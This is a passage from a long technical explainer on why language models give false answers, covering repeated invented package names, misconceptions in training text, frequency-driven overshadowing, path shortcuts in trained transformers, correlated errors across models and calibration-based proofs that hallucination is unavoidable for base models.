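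Agreement between samples also remained a good sign of a correct answer. On MATH-500, the larger Qwen3 model's agreement had an AUROC of 0.94 with reasoning on and 0.96 with it off. On the other four benchmarks, the scores were 0.83 and 0.89. Tan and colleagues found a much lower score of 0.46 for semantic entropy because they isolated the errors that never vary, whereas Althoubi's tests include errors of every kind.

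Most of this evidence concerns mistakes in mathematics, which a model can make without holding any false belief about the world. Reasoning may have a different effect on errors such as wrong birthdays and invented books, since a model cannot work out a date it never learned.

### Invented package names

Software packages allow a cleaner test, because the false answer is an exact name. A package is published code that programmers install by name from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Models that write code sometimes call for packages that don't exist. A program can check each name against the registry, and nobody has to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. Security researchers are interested in these invented names because an attacker can register one that models often produce, publish malicious code under it, and wait for someone to install it on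 a model's advice.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) reused the prompts from a large earlier experiment on models from 2023 and 2024. The earlier researchers picked 500 prompts that had led a model to invent a Python package and ran each one ten more times. Of the invented names, 43% came back all ten times and 39% never came back.

The same models, doing the same sort of task, produced both errors that fit the single-route claim and errors that came up once and never returned. Most of the names that never returned must have had a probability well below 50%, because a name with that probability would be absent from all ten runs only about once in a thousand tests. A name with a probability of 10% would be absent 35% of the time. The names that returned every time were mostly highly probable, and fewer than a fifth of all the names returned in some runs but not others.

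The way the researchers chose the prompts favored names that a model invents often. A name that a model gives half of the time is five times as likely to turn up in an initial run as one it gives a tenth of the time. The 43% is therefore a reasonable estimate for the invented names that users see, but the share of fixed names among all those a model might invent is surely lower.

Newer models make these errors too. In April 2026, Churilov ran the old prompts on five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned didn't exist. Churilov ran each prompt only once per model, so we can't tell whether the same prompt would produce the same name again. But names did recur across different prompts. The 104 names that all five models invented made up less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names but 42% of all appearances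 of invented names.

Results from greedy decoding also suggest that many invented names aren't just unlucky draws. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that, averaged over the models tested, 24.7% of the Python packages suggested under ordinary sampling didn't exist, compared with 19.3% under greedy decoding. If random draws caused the whole problem, greedy decoding would have removed it. These are overall rates, however, and a name chosen under greedy decoding may be only slightly more probable than the alternatives, as with the birthday.

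Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, found that randomness had even less effect in Rust, a programming language whose packages are called crates. About 22% of the crates that six models referred to didn't exist, and changing the temperature made only small and inconsistent differences to that rate. For one Qwen model, the rate stayed between 20.65% and 21.10% at temperatures from 0 to 5. A temperature of 5 normally produces gibberish, so some other sampling limit may have reduced its effect.

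The most frequent false name in that study, "thread", appeared 1,086 times. It is the name of a real part of Rust's standard library, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models were treating built-in parts of the language as separate crates. Other names near the top of their list, such as "trefcell" and "thashset", look like extraction errors. These two are the standard names RefCell and HashSet with a stray "t" in front, probably because the program that extracted the names misread a tab character.

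Churilov had a related problem. An earlier version of his list of shared inventions included 26 names that came from correct code, where the name used inside a program differs from the name of the package. Such faults are a particular hazard in studies of repetition because a flaw in the extraction program recurs as reliably as an error by the model.

### Repeated answers without a false source

In these experiments, false answers tend to vary when many values would be equally plausible, as with a stranger's birthday or the function of an obscure protein. They tend to repeat when something narrows the choice, such as a naming convention, a short list of options, or a chain of reasoning that goes wrong in the same place. Popular misconceptions probably repeat too, and OATML excluded them from its target for that reason. Tan and colleagues suggest that misconceptions in the training text and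 biases from later training may cause self-consistent errors, but they didn't sort the errors by cause and leave the question to future experiments.

A false answer can keep coming back even if it isn't written down anywhere in the training text. The clearest evidence for this comes from *Skills That Don't Exist* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which studied invented names for "skills". A skill is a small file of instructions for an AI agent on how to do a particular task. Agents can download skills from public registries, much as programmers download packages. Anthropic published the standard for these files in December 2025, after the training data of most of the tested models ended.

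The models still invented names. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was one of the models trained too early to have learned about the standard, yet it gave its most frequent invented name for a request 7.8 times in ten on average. No document in its training text could have listed a skill under that name in registries that didn't exist yet, so the claim that such a skill was available was new, even if the words in it had appeared in the training text.

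Many of the words in these names were already in use. Some names described a general ability, such as "file-system-operations", and others belonged to familiar products, such as "visual-studio-code". Of the 5,669 distinct names that the tested systems wrongly gave, 851 belong to real packages on PyPI or npm. A model can take a real name from one setting, use it in another where it is wrong, and repeat the error almost every time.

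Two features of the experiment complicate this reading. The prompts required names made of lower-case words joined by hyphens, which left the models fewer ways to vary their answers. Yuan and colleagues also told the models that predated the standard to search the web before answering, so search results may have suggested some of the names. Both features could help produce the same name repeatedly, even if the training text contained no false statement about a skill.

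As another example, Althoubi cites an experiment by Kaihua Ding in which reordering the options in multiple-choice tests cut the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%. Part of the agreement between samples had come from the options' positions. A model that is biased towards the second option will repeat a false answer whenever it is listed second, even if nobody has ever written that answer as a fact.

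False answers to arithmetic questions can also repeat. GPT-3's false product for 1241 × 123 came from greedy decoding, so the same prompt would have produced it every time, even though it is unlikely to appear on any web page.

Varying answers also don't necessarily mean that a model is guessing. If asked ten times, at a temperature of 1, for the height of the Australian mountain with two published figures, a model would probably give both. The outdated figure has an obvious source, since people published it as fact for years.

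## Do false answers come from the training text?

The claim that false answers come from the training text is most convincing for popular misconceptions. *TruthfulQA*, the 2021 benchmark with the questions about cracked knuckles and smashed mirrors, focuses on these misconceptions.

### Questions built on misconceptions

Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, in 38 categories such as health, law and conspiracy theories. They tested a first batch on the largest version of GPT-3 and dropped the questions it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model. GPT-3 did best with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, giving true answers to 58% of the questions. A person who answered 250 of them scored 94%.

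Larger models generally did worse. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family, which resembles GPT-3, was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. Imitation would explain this, since a larger model predicts its training text better, including the false parts. Another explanation is that small models often avoided falsehood by saying nothing useful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered "You smash a mirror." But evasive answers can't be the whole explanation, because larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, which compared the probabilities they gave to true and false answers instead of having them write their own.

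Odd wording doesn't seem to cause the false answers either. Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better than smaller ones on the altered questions. Paraphrasing the original questions changed the scores little.

This is good evidence that the models had learned common misconceptions from human writing, although it comes from patterns in the scores, not a search of the training text. It is weaker evidence that the false answer was the only likely one, because a question could stay in the first batch even if GPT-3 sometimes answered it correctly.

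The trend with size is now mainly of historical interest, because it comes from models trained mostly to imitate text. Lin and colleagues suggested that post-training would help more than extra size. They later added results for newer models, including OpenAI's InstructGPT, trained to follow instructions, and WebGPT, which could search the web. The newer models did better, but the best still scored far below the human.

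### When a common association displaces a rarer fact

A model can give a highly probable false answer even if everything in its training text is true. In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) imagine a text that states "Brand A shoes are red" 1,000 times as often as "Brand B shoes are blue". A model that ignores the brand and always predicts "red" is wrong in only one of every 1,001 such sentences, so training does little to teach it the exception. If its probabilities match the overall frequencies of the two colors, it gives the false answer "red" a probability of 99.9% for Brand B, even though no sentence in the text says that Brand B shoes are red.

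In the notation used earlier, the model should learn p(colour | brand, shoes) but learns p(colour | shoes). Real models rarely ignore a detail like the brand completely. The researchers used beam search to list several candidate answers to questions from PopQA, a test of factual knowledge that includes many obscure subjects. Meta's Llama 3 8B answered 24% of the questions correctly, but the right answer was on its list for 49%. For about a quarter of the questions, the model listed the right answer but ranked another one higher. An answer can be on the list even if the model gives it a low probability, so this doesn't show that the two answers had similar probabilities.

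Yeom and colleagues found that post-trained models gave the right answer substantial probability in 16% to 47% of the cases where they answered wrongly, and the share rose with model size. The range fell to 3% to 10% in a narrower count that excluded wrong answers beginning with the same token as the right one.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, tested the effect of frequency directly. "Overshadowing" is their term for when a common association makes a model disregard part of the question. In their example, a model asked for a famous singer in North Korea names Kim Jong Un. An earlier paper, *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024), gives a simple test for it. If deleting a condition such as "singer" from the question barely changes the model's probabilities, the model was probably ignoring that condition.

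For the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on artificial sentences made of randomly chosen tokens, so they knew exactly what the text contained. Each common pattern had a rarer partner that shared some of its words, as "Happy New Year" and "Happy Groundhog Day" do. The common pattern appeared between 2 and 100 times as often. The researchers then measured how often the model gave the common ending to the rarer prompt, and divided this by how often it gave that ending to the common prompt, where it was correct. This relative error rate, R, followed

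R = α log(P / P₀),

where P is the ratio of the two frequencies, and α and P₀ are constants fitted to the results. According to this formula, going from 5:1 to 10:1 raises the error rate by as much as going from 50:1 to 100:1. The formula can hold only over a limited range, because it grows without limit, whereas R should not go much above 1.

The error rate also rose with model size, even though the text contained no falsehoods to imitate. A decline in truthfulness with size, as on TruthfulQA, is therefore not enough to show that a model is copying false statements.

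### Wrong answers from models that hold the facts

Common associations may also mislead a model that can recall the relevant facts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, July 2026) tested this with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gave a description that fitted both scientists, then added a fact that ruled one out. For example, a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" could be Enrico Fermi but not Albert Einstein. The researchers worried that a model might choose Einstein anyway, because "special relativity" so often appears with his name.

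The study tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and two versions of DeepSeek V3.2, without web search. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did. The study also used separate questions to test whether the model knew the deciding fact about each scientist. In 36% to 80% of the errors, the model had answered both of these questions correctly.

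Those percentages understate the importance of missing knowledge, because the models knew both facts in most of the questions. With little reasoning, Claude was wrong 40% of the time when it didn't know both facts and 19% of the time when it did, which is still high for a choice between two names. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, six of the eight combinations of model and reasoning setting made no errors.

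Hu and colleagues attribute these mistakes to associations that are frequent in the training text, and cite McKenna and colleagues' 2023 work among earlier research on models' reliance on memorised or frequent patterns. But their data rule out a simple version of this theory, that models just favour famous names. The wrong scientist was the more famous of the two, judged by Wikipedia page views, page length and links, in 61% of the questions, and every model had a lower error rate on those questions than on the rest. For GPT-5.2 with more reasoning, the error rate was 8.2% when the wrong scientist was more famous and 13.5% otherwise.

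The researchers suggest that the relevant association is narrower, between a scientist and a particular award, institution or field. They could not check this, because the models' developers have not published their training text.

### Shortcuts through a network of true statements

The phrase "most probable path" suggests a model that moves from word to word along routes learned in training. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Hallucinations Arise?*, made such paths explicit and checkable by representing knowledge as a graph. Each node stands for something, such as a person, and each arrow stands for a relation between two nodes. They then trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models, to write out paths through the graph one node at a time.

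One experiment used a graph of 10 nodes, in which each possible arrow had a 40% chance of being present. The researchers produced 225,808 subgraphs from it, each containing only some of its nodes and arrows, and almost 4 million training examples. Each example listed the arrows of one subgraph, named a start and an end, and gave a path between them that used only the listed arrows. To get new examples right, a model had to use only the arrows in the prompt, even when it had learned others from the full graph.

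The researchers recorded whether each arrow in the model's answer was in the full graph, and whether the answer used only arrows from the subgraph in the prompt. The model learned the full graph first. Early in training, it often used arrows that were in the full graph but missing from the prompt. Dai and colleagues call this path reuse. For example, if a prompt links John to Kim and Kim to Scott, a model that has learned a direct link from John to Scott may use it, although the prompt doesn't include it. With enough examples, the model largely stopped reusing paths, but with only 0.1% of the examples (about 4,000), path reuse persisted however long training went on.

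Path reuse is the closest match to the popular idea that a model follows a route from its training text. But the reused link is true in the full graph and wrong only for the prompt, much like a summary that contradicts the article it is based on. Path reuse therefore doesn't explain how a model comes to say something false about the world.

Dai and colleagues ran a separate experiment with graphs of 1,000 nodes grouped into communities, with many arrows inside each community and few between them. The prompt gave only a start and an end, so the model had to recall the route. They trained the model on 90% of the shortest paths and counted an answer as correct only if every arrow in it existed in the graph.

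Accuracy rose at first and then fell as training continued. In one graph with 100 communities, it was 97.0% at the seventh pass through the training data and 83.1% at the 49th. In a graph with 10 larger communities, it fell only from 99.8% to 98.3%. The model's false links usually skipped to a node that should have come later, most often three steps away. The researchers call this path compression. For example, if David is linked to John and John to Kim, the model may link David directly to Kim.

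A compressed path contains a false link between two nodes. Every path in the training data was valid, so the second node never came directly after the first there, though both appeared in the same paths. The false link results from the training text, even though all of that text was true.

Dai and colleagues explain this with a simple formula. They assume that the model's probability for the next node mixes the nodes one step away with those further off:

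P(y | x) = λ₁T₁(x, y) + λ₂T₂(x, y) + …,

where Tᵢ(x, y) is the chance of getting from x to y in i random steps along the arrows, and the weights λᵢ are what the model has learned. Correct answers need all the weight on λ₁.

Suppose David has arrows to three people, and two of them have a single arrow each, to Kim. A random walk from David reaches each of the three people in one step with probability 1/3, and reaches Kim in two steps with probability 2/3. If λ₁ is 0.6 and λ₂ is 0.4, each of the three true neighbours gets 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.20, provided no two-step route also leads to them. Kim gets 0.4 × 2/3 ≈ 0.27. Greedy decoding would then link David directly to Kim, even though the model gives more weight to single steps. Kim's total is higher because two routes lead there, and because the two people in between have no other arrows, so all their probability passes to Kim. This fits the experiment,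 in which the model tended to skip nodes with few outgoing arrows. However, the formula is an assumption about what the network learns and was not measured from its weights.

The networks trained on these graphs were very different from a commercial chatbot. They were tiny, were trained on the same paths dozens of times, and had to give a path even when they hadn't learned one. Further training that rewarded valid links also reversed some of the damage, raising accuracy by up to about 30 percentage points.

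Two further tests used ordinary language. In one, Dai and colleagues had a Gemini model write short stories based on paths through a 500-person graph, then trained new models on the stories. In the other, they trained a small model on DocRED, a collection of documents with a hand-checked record of how the people and things in them are related. In both tests, the models skipped more intermediate names later in training than when they performed best. But a story that goes straight from David to Kim may leave John out without saying anything false. These results show that shortcuts can form in models trained on prose, but not how many of a chatbot's false statements those shortcuts cause.

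### Tracing false answers to documents

A more direct approach is to search the training text for the false answer. Few developers allow access to their training text, but the Allen Institute for AI has made the text for its OLMo models public. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches trillions of tokens of training text for matches with a model's output.

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the tool starts from each word of the output and finds the longest run of tokens that also appears word for word in the training text. It uses a sorted index of the whole text, so it doesn't have to read through it each time. It then discards any match that lies inside a longer one. In a short biography of Celine Dion, it matched separate phrases giving her date of birth, her home town, and her win at the 1988 Eurovision Song Contest.

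Matches like these need careful interpretation, because a false sentence can consist entirely of phrases from true ones. If "was born in Lyon" appears in a document about one novelist and "won the prize in 1988" appears in a document about another, both phrases would match in a false biography that combined them.

A failed search also doesn't prove that there was no source, because the source may have used different words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code after changing the names of variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on passages of seven tokens, but on passages longer than 15 it ranked the true source much lower than a rival method did, because each changed name broke the match.

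Influence functions estimate how much a model's output would change if training had given a particular document more or less weight, so they don't require the output to match the document's wording. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) used them to compare factual questions with reasoning questions. Answers to factual questions depended more on individual documents, and those documents were more specific and infrequent. A single bad document could therefore plausibly cause a false answer about an obscure fact. But a document can have a strong influence without stating the answer, so a high influence score doesn't prove that the model copied it.

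In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed search for the sources of false answers. They took false statements from models of the GPT-4 generation and earlier, and checked whether the training text contained the correct fact, the false one, or neither. The results depended heavily on the subject.

For eight models, the researchers found between 38% and 72% of the invented software package names in a large body of training text. Their counts add up to 176 of 367 names, or 48%. For most of the models, however, they had to search a public collection as a stand-in for the real training text. OLMo was the only model whose actual training text they could search, and it had the lowest share, at 28 of 73 names (38%).

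Even these matches were often not false statements. When the researchers read some of the documents, they found names that belonged to a file in someone's own project, part of another package, or a program in a different language. One invented package, "rest_framework", was a real name that the model had copied and used in the wrong place. Programmers use that name in their code, but the package index lists the software as "djangorestframework".

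Other kinds of false answer had less support in the training text. The researchers asked models to describe famous meetings between people whose lives never overlapped, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. When a model described such a meeting, the two names rarely appeared together in any training document. When models gave the wrong university for a US senator, the training text often contained a Wikipedia article with the right one.

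These findings separate two things that the single-route claim treats as one. A model can copy a falsehood that someone wrote, or it can produce a new falsehood from true text:

| False answer | Closest thing in the training text |
| --- | --- |
| A smashed mirror brings seven years of bad luck | The same false statement |
| A real name given as the name of a package | The same name, correctly used for something else |
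| Brand B shoes are red | A true statement about Brand A |
| David is directly linked to Kim | True paths that contain both names |
| Nietzsche met Watt | Usually, documents that mention only one of them |

Only the superstition is copied from a false statement in the training text. Removing such statements could prevent errors like it, but not the others.

### Falsehoods that models write themselves

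Post-training adds a source of false answers that a search of the original text would miss. In reinforcement learning, a model answers questions and a program adjusts its weights to make the rewarded responses more probable. The reward usually depends on the final answer alone, but the adjustment applies to the whole response, including the reasoning. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) gives the example of a model that wrongly places Mount Everest in Arizona during its reasoning, then correctly names the mountain in its answer. The reward for the right answer also reinforces the false location.

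Atmakuru and Goyal tested six open models, the largest with 30 billion weights. They collected false statements from the models' reasoning behind correct answers and turned each into a multiple-choice question, with the false statement as one of four options. They compared how often the model chose it before and after the training step that had rewarded it. On average, the rate rose by 4.83 percentage points and stayed higher for the rest of training. For false statements from questions outside the training set, it rose by only 0.17 points. Models learned false statements that they had corrected in the next sentence about as well as those they had left uncorrected.

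A five-point increase is modest, and choosing an option isn't the same as making the statement unprompted in a conversation. But the probabilities the models assigned to the false statements also rose sharply after the rewarded step, and roughly a quarter to a half of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained false facts.

If "training text" includes these responses, the false statement is in it. But the model wrote the statement first, so its presence there can't explain the original error.

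### Do different models make the same errors?

Developers train their models on much of the same public text. If false answers come from that text, different models should often give the same ones. Tan and colleagues found little overlap in self-consistent errors, which are wrong answers that never vary in meaning. A Llama model with 70 billion weights consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where a Qwen model with 14 billion weights made one.

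Studies of multiple-choice questions have found much more agreement. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from hundreds of models on two public leaderboards. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on the Helm leaderboard and 42% of the time on Hugging Face's.

In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) asked models about things that don't exist. One model made up a concept, wrote a question about it with four options, and marked one option as correct. Another model answered the question without seeing anything else about the concept. Across 13 models, the answers matched the marked option 54% of the time. When the first model wrote a paragraph about the concept before writing the question, the answers matched 86% of the time, although the second model never saw the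 paragraph.

| Study | What the percentage counts | Agreement | Expected from even guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tan and colleagues | Qwen's fixed errors that Llama also made consistently, free answers | 9.6% | Close to zero |
| Kim and colleagues, Helm | Same wrong option when both models were wrong, four options | 60% | 33% |
| Kim and colleagues, Hugging Face | Same wrong option when both models were wrong, mostly ten options | 42% | 13% |
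| Zhou and colleagues, question only | Choice of the option that the other model had marked, four options | 54% | 25% |
| Zhou and colleagues, question based on a paragraph | Choice of the option that the other model had marked, four options | 86% | 25% |

The percentages conflict less than they seem to, because they have different denominators. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, whereas Tan and colleagues' 9.6% is a share of all the questions on which Qwen made a fixed error, including those that the much larger Llama model answered correctly. Suppose Llama was wrong on 40% of these questions, gave a fixed answer on half of those, and matched Qwen on half of those fixed answers. The overlap would be 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10%, even though the two models agreed half the time when both made fixed errors. The 9.6% figure therefore can't show that models rarely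 share errors when both are wrong, and it covers only one pair of models.

The small number of options also makes agreement more likely, as in Althoubi's multiple-choice tests. A common correction subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides the result by the largest value it could have had. This gives (0.60 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.40, for Helm and about 0.34 for the Hugging Face leaderboard. The correction removes most of the difference between the two leaderboards, but a good deal of agreement remains.

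Guessing evenly among the wrong options is a poor baseline, though, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If independent test-takers who get a question wrong choose its three wrong options 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, two of them will agree in 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 54% of cases. An option may be tempting because it repeats a common misconception, or because it results from forgetting a minus sign. Only the misconception would point to a false statement in the training text. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a better baseline, which estimates from other models how often wrong answers to each question coincide. This isolates the extra similarity between two particular models, but it also removes any agreement that all the models share, including agreement that comes from text they were all trained on.

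Question format can create agreement in other ways. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, changed the order of the options for 24 models. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern in the models' answers followed the option's letter rather than its content. But this pattern came mostly from one very small Llama model, so a shared bias toward certain letters is unlikely to explain the high agreement among better models.

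Kim and colleagues found that when more accurate models erred, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer, even if they came from different companies and had different designs. One possible explanation is that better models learn the same text more thoroughly, including its mistakes. Another is that they make fewer random errors, so those that remain are mostly the most plausible wrong answers. Mistakes in the answer key would have the same effect, since good models would give the same right answer and all be marked wrong.

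Models also strongly agree on wrong answers in specialised subjects. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%, although at least one model answered correctly on 98% of the questions. The study attributes the errors to shared misconceptions, often encouraged by an attractive wrong option, but agreement alone can't separate the effect of a shared misconception from that of an attractive option.

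The best evidence that models can agree without a common false source comes from Zhou and colleagues' experiment with invented concepts. Nobody had written about these concepts, so the models could not have read the answers. The options contained some clues. In questions based on a paragraph, for example, the marked option was often the longest. But always choosing the longest option would have scored lower than the models did, and the researchers did much worse than the models when they tried to guess.

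The same experiment is evidence against the idea that the models were picking the most probable text. For four open models, the researchers calculated each option's probability as a free answer to the question, adjusted for length. The most probable option was the marked one on only about a third of the questions written without a paragraph. The models must have used other information, perhaps by comparing the options with one another.

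Invented software names provide a test without answer options. Zheng and colleagues studied the packages that models invented in Rust code, and separated names that really belonged to the language's built-in modules from the rest. Of the distinct module names, 55% came from more than one model, compared with 25% of the other names. Extraction faults, such as the stray "t" in "trefcell", may have inflated both figures. The difference still makes sense, because built-in names such as "thread" are common in every model's training text. The models probably share the error because they were trained on the same true text.

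## Why would a model trained only on true text say false things?

In the examples of the two shoe brands and David and Kim, the training text was true but contained a pattern that misled the model. A model can also learn to say false things from text with no misleading pattern. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved this for what they call arbitrary facts, which no rule connects to other facts. Their example is the statement that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday because of its good reviews. A phone keyboard that suggests the next word should treat sentences like this as plausible, since people write them all the time. But if the same program writes such sentences by itself, about other people and lunches, nearly all of them will be false.

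Other facts are systematic, such as 572 being less than 120,523. A model can learn the rule for comparing numbers and apply it to numbers it has never seen, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for errors on such facts.

In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues extended the argument to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". Their proof compares writing true statements with recognising them.

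### Recognising true statements

A finite collection of plausible statements consists of a set V of valid statements and a set E of errors, with |V| and |E| members respectively. The source of the training text produces each statement x with probability p(x) and never produces an error. The trained model produces x with probability p̂(x). Its error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ gives to E, which is how often the model produces a false statement when sampled at a temperature of 1.

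The recognition task is called "is it valid?". Someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, they draw a statement from the source. If it lands tails, they pick one of the errors at random, each with probability 1/|E|. The task is to tell from the statement alone whether it is valid. Any language model can serve as a classifier here, by labelling a statement valid if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E| and an error otherwise. The share of wrong labels is err_iiv (for "is it valid"). Theorem 1 then states that

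err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term is δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|, where A is the set of all statements above the threshold. It measures the gap between how often the model produces statements from A and how often the source does. This is a weak form of miscalibration because it compares the probabilities at only one threshold.

Suppose, for example, that the source gives the birthdays of 100 people, all equally often, and the training text covers 80 of them. There are 100 valid statements and 36,400 errors, 364 for each person. The model has memorised the 80 birthdays and gives each a probability of 1%. The training text doesn't include the other 20 birthdays, so the model spreads the remaining 20% of the probability evenly over all 365 dates for each of those people. Each of these 7,300 statements gets a probability of 1/36,500, just below the threshold of 1/36,400.

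As a classifier, this model labels every error correctly. Its only mistake is to label the 20 true birthdays missing from its training data as errors too. Those birthdays make up 20% of the valid half of the test, so err_iiv is 10%. The model and the source both assign 80% of the probability to the known birthdays, so δ is zero. The theorem therefore guarantees an error rate of at least 20% − 0.27%, or 19.73%. The actual rate is 364/365 of 20%, or 19.95%.

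The proof treats statements above and below the threshold separately. Above it, the only possible mistake is to label an error as valid. Each such error comes up in the test with probability 1/(2|E|), because the coin has to land tails first. The model gives the same error a probability of more than 1/|E|, over twice as much. So the model's error rate above the threshold is at least twice its misclassification rate there.

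In the set B of statements below the threshold, the only possible mistake is to label a valid statement as an error. Valid statements from B come up in the test with probability p(B)/2, so twice the misclassification rate from B is p(B). The model's probability for B differs from p(B) by δ. Valid statements account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's probability, because there are at most |V| of them and each has probability at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least p(B) − δ − |V|/|E|, must belong to errors. Adding the results for statements above and below the threshold gives the theorem.

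Kalai and colleagues point out that this result holds for any method of fitting probabilities to text, and that human speakers also produce one word at a time. The proof doesn't depend on tokens or the order in which a model writes them. The path dependence described earlier can add errors, but a model that produced whole statements in a single step would still be subject to this bound.

### Models that avoid errors by predicting badly

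It is easy to think of models that never say anything false, so the theorem can look wrong at first. Horokh and Rizzo (2026) check it against three such models in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai.

A perfect copy of the source makes no errors and recognises nearly every valid statement, so the bound is about zero. A model that always replies "I don't know" also makes no errors. It recognises no other valid statement, so the first term of the bound is close to 100%, but δ is just as large and cancels it, because "I don't know" is much rarer in the source.

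The third model repeats valid statements from its training text at random. In the lecture notes, that text contains every valid statement, so the model identifies them all as valid. If the text covers only 80 of 100 birthdays, the model assigns all its probability to those 80, while the source assigns them 80%, so δ is 20%, which again cancels the first term.

A model can therefore avoid errors if it has learned almost every fact or if it is miscalibrated. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Their example is a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This system would never hallucinate, but it would predict text very badly.

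Base models don't only repeat statements they have seen, because training reduces their cross-entropy loss. This loss is the average of −ln p̂(x) over statements from the source, so a statement adds a lot to it if the model gave that statement a very low probability. The model that repeats 80 birthdays gives the other 20 a probability of zero, which makes its loss infinite because −ln 0 is infinite. If a model instead spreads 20% of its probability over the unknown dates, each missing birthday that comes up has a loss of only ln 36,500, or about 10.5 nats. To give some probability to true statements it has never seen, a model also has to give some to false ones that look just like them.

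### What the local optimum is

The link between loss and calibration is where "local optimum" enters the theory. Take a trained model and multiply the probability of every statement in A by the same number s, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to one. The total before rescaling is 1 + (s − 1)p̂(A), so the loss becomes

L(s) = L(1) − p(A) ln s + ln(1 + (s − 1)p̂(A)).

Its derivative with respect to s is

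−p(A)/s + p̂(A)/(1 + (s − 1)p̂(A)),

and at s = 1, where the model is unchanged, this equals p̂(A) − p(A). The size of the derivative is exactly δ. If δ isn't zero, a small change in s lowers the loss, so the model was not at a local minimum. At a local minimum, δ has to be zero, as long as the model is able to make this kind of change.

Suppose the birthday model is overconfident and gives the 80 known birthdays 90% of its probability, leaving 10% for the rest. The derivative is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10, so reducing s lowers the loss. The loss is lowest at s = 4/9, where the known birthdays get 80% of the probability. This adjustment lowers the average loss by 0.044 nats but doubles the error rate, from about 10% to about 20%.

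The optimum is a property of the whole model, reached by adjusting its parameters (weights), and doesn't make any particular false answer an optimum. Changing s moves the probabilities of many statements at once, and when the loss is lowest, all 365 dates for an unknown person are still equally probable. So the model isn't stuck on one wrong answer, although the claim that language models hallucinate because they sit at a local optimum could suggest that it is.

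A δ of zero doesn't mean that a model is good, either. A model that gives all 36,500 birthday statements the same probability also has a δ of zero, but 99.7% of what it writes is false.

Vempala leaves out a condition on what the model can change when he says that any local optimum of the loss is calibrated. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample from logistic regression, a simple statistical method that fits an S-shaped curve. One group of points is spread evenly along a line from −3 to 1, and a second, equally large group from −1 to 3. Where the groups overlap, a point is equally likely to belong to either, and everywhere else its group is certain. The correct probabilities form two sharp steps, which an S-shaped curve can't reproduce, so logistic regression gives wrong probabilities even when its loss is as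 low as the method allows.

Błasiok and colleagues show that a model is calibrated if no simple adjustment to its outputs would reduce the loss. A zero gradient doesn't guarantee this, because the model may have no parameters that could make the adjustment. Large neural networks probably have such parameters, since a few extra layers would be enough.

The adjustment is harder for a language model than multiplying by s suggests, because the model controls only the probability of each next token. To make a whole class of answers less probable, it has to start changing its probabilities at the first token. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue that training will correct the probabilities of answers grouped by meaning if the model can easily predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give an answer from each group. The model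 doesn't need to predict which answer is correct. They fully prove only part of this argument, and the rest assumes that training doesn't leave "easy wins" unused.

The loss in the derivation is the loss on new text from the source. A model that only repeated its training documents would have the lowest loss on those documents. Błasiok and colleagues use this difference to explain why an earlier generation of image classifiers, which fitted small datasets almost perfectly, were badly calibrated. Large language models train on so much text, often seeing each document only once, that their loss on the training text is nearly the same as their loss on new text.

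### Estimating what the training text leaves out

The example assumed that 20 of 100 birthdays were missing. With real text, nobody can count the missing facts, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate them, which I. J. Good published in 1953. If we set aside one of N training examples at random, its fact is absent from the others only if it appears exactly once in the text. The chance of this is the singleton rate, sr, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. The fact in the next example from the source should be new with about the same probability.

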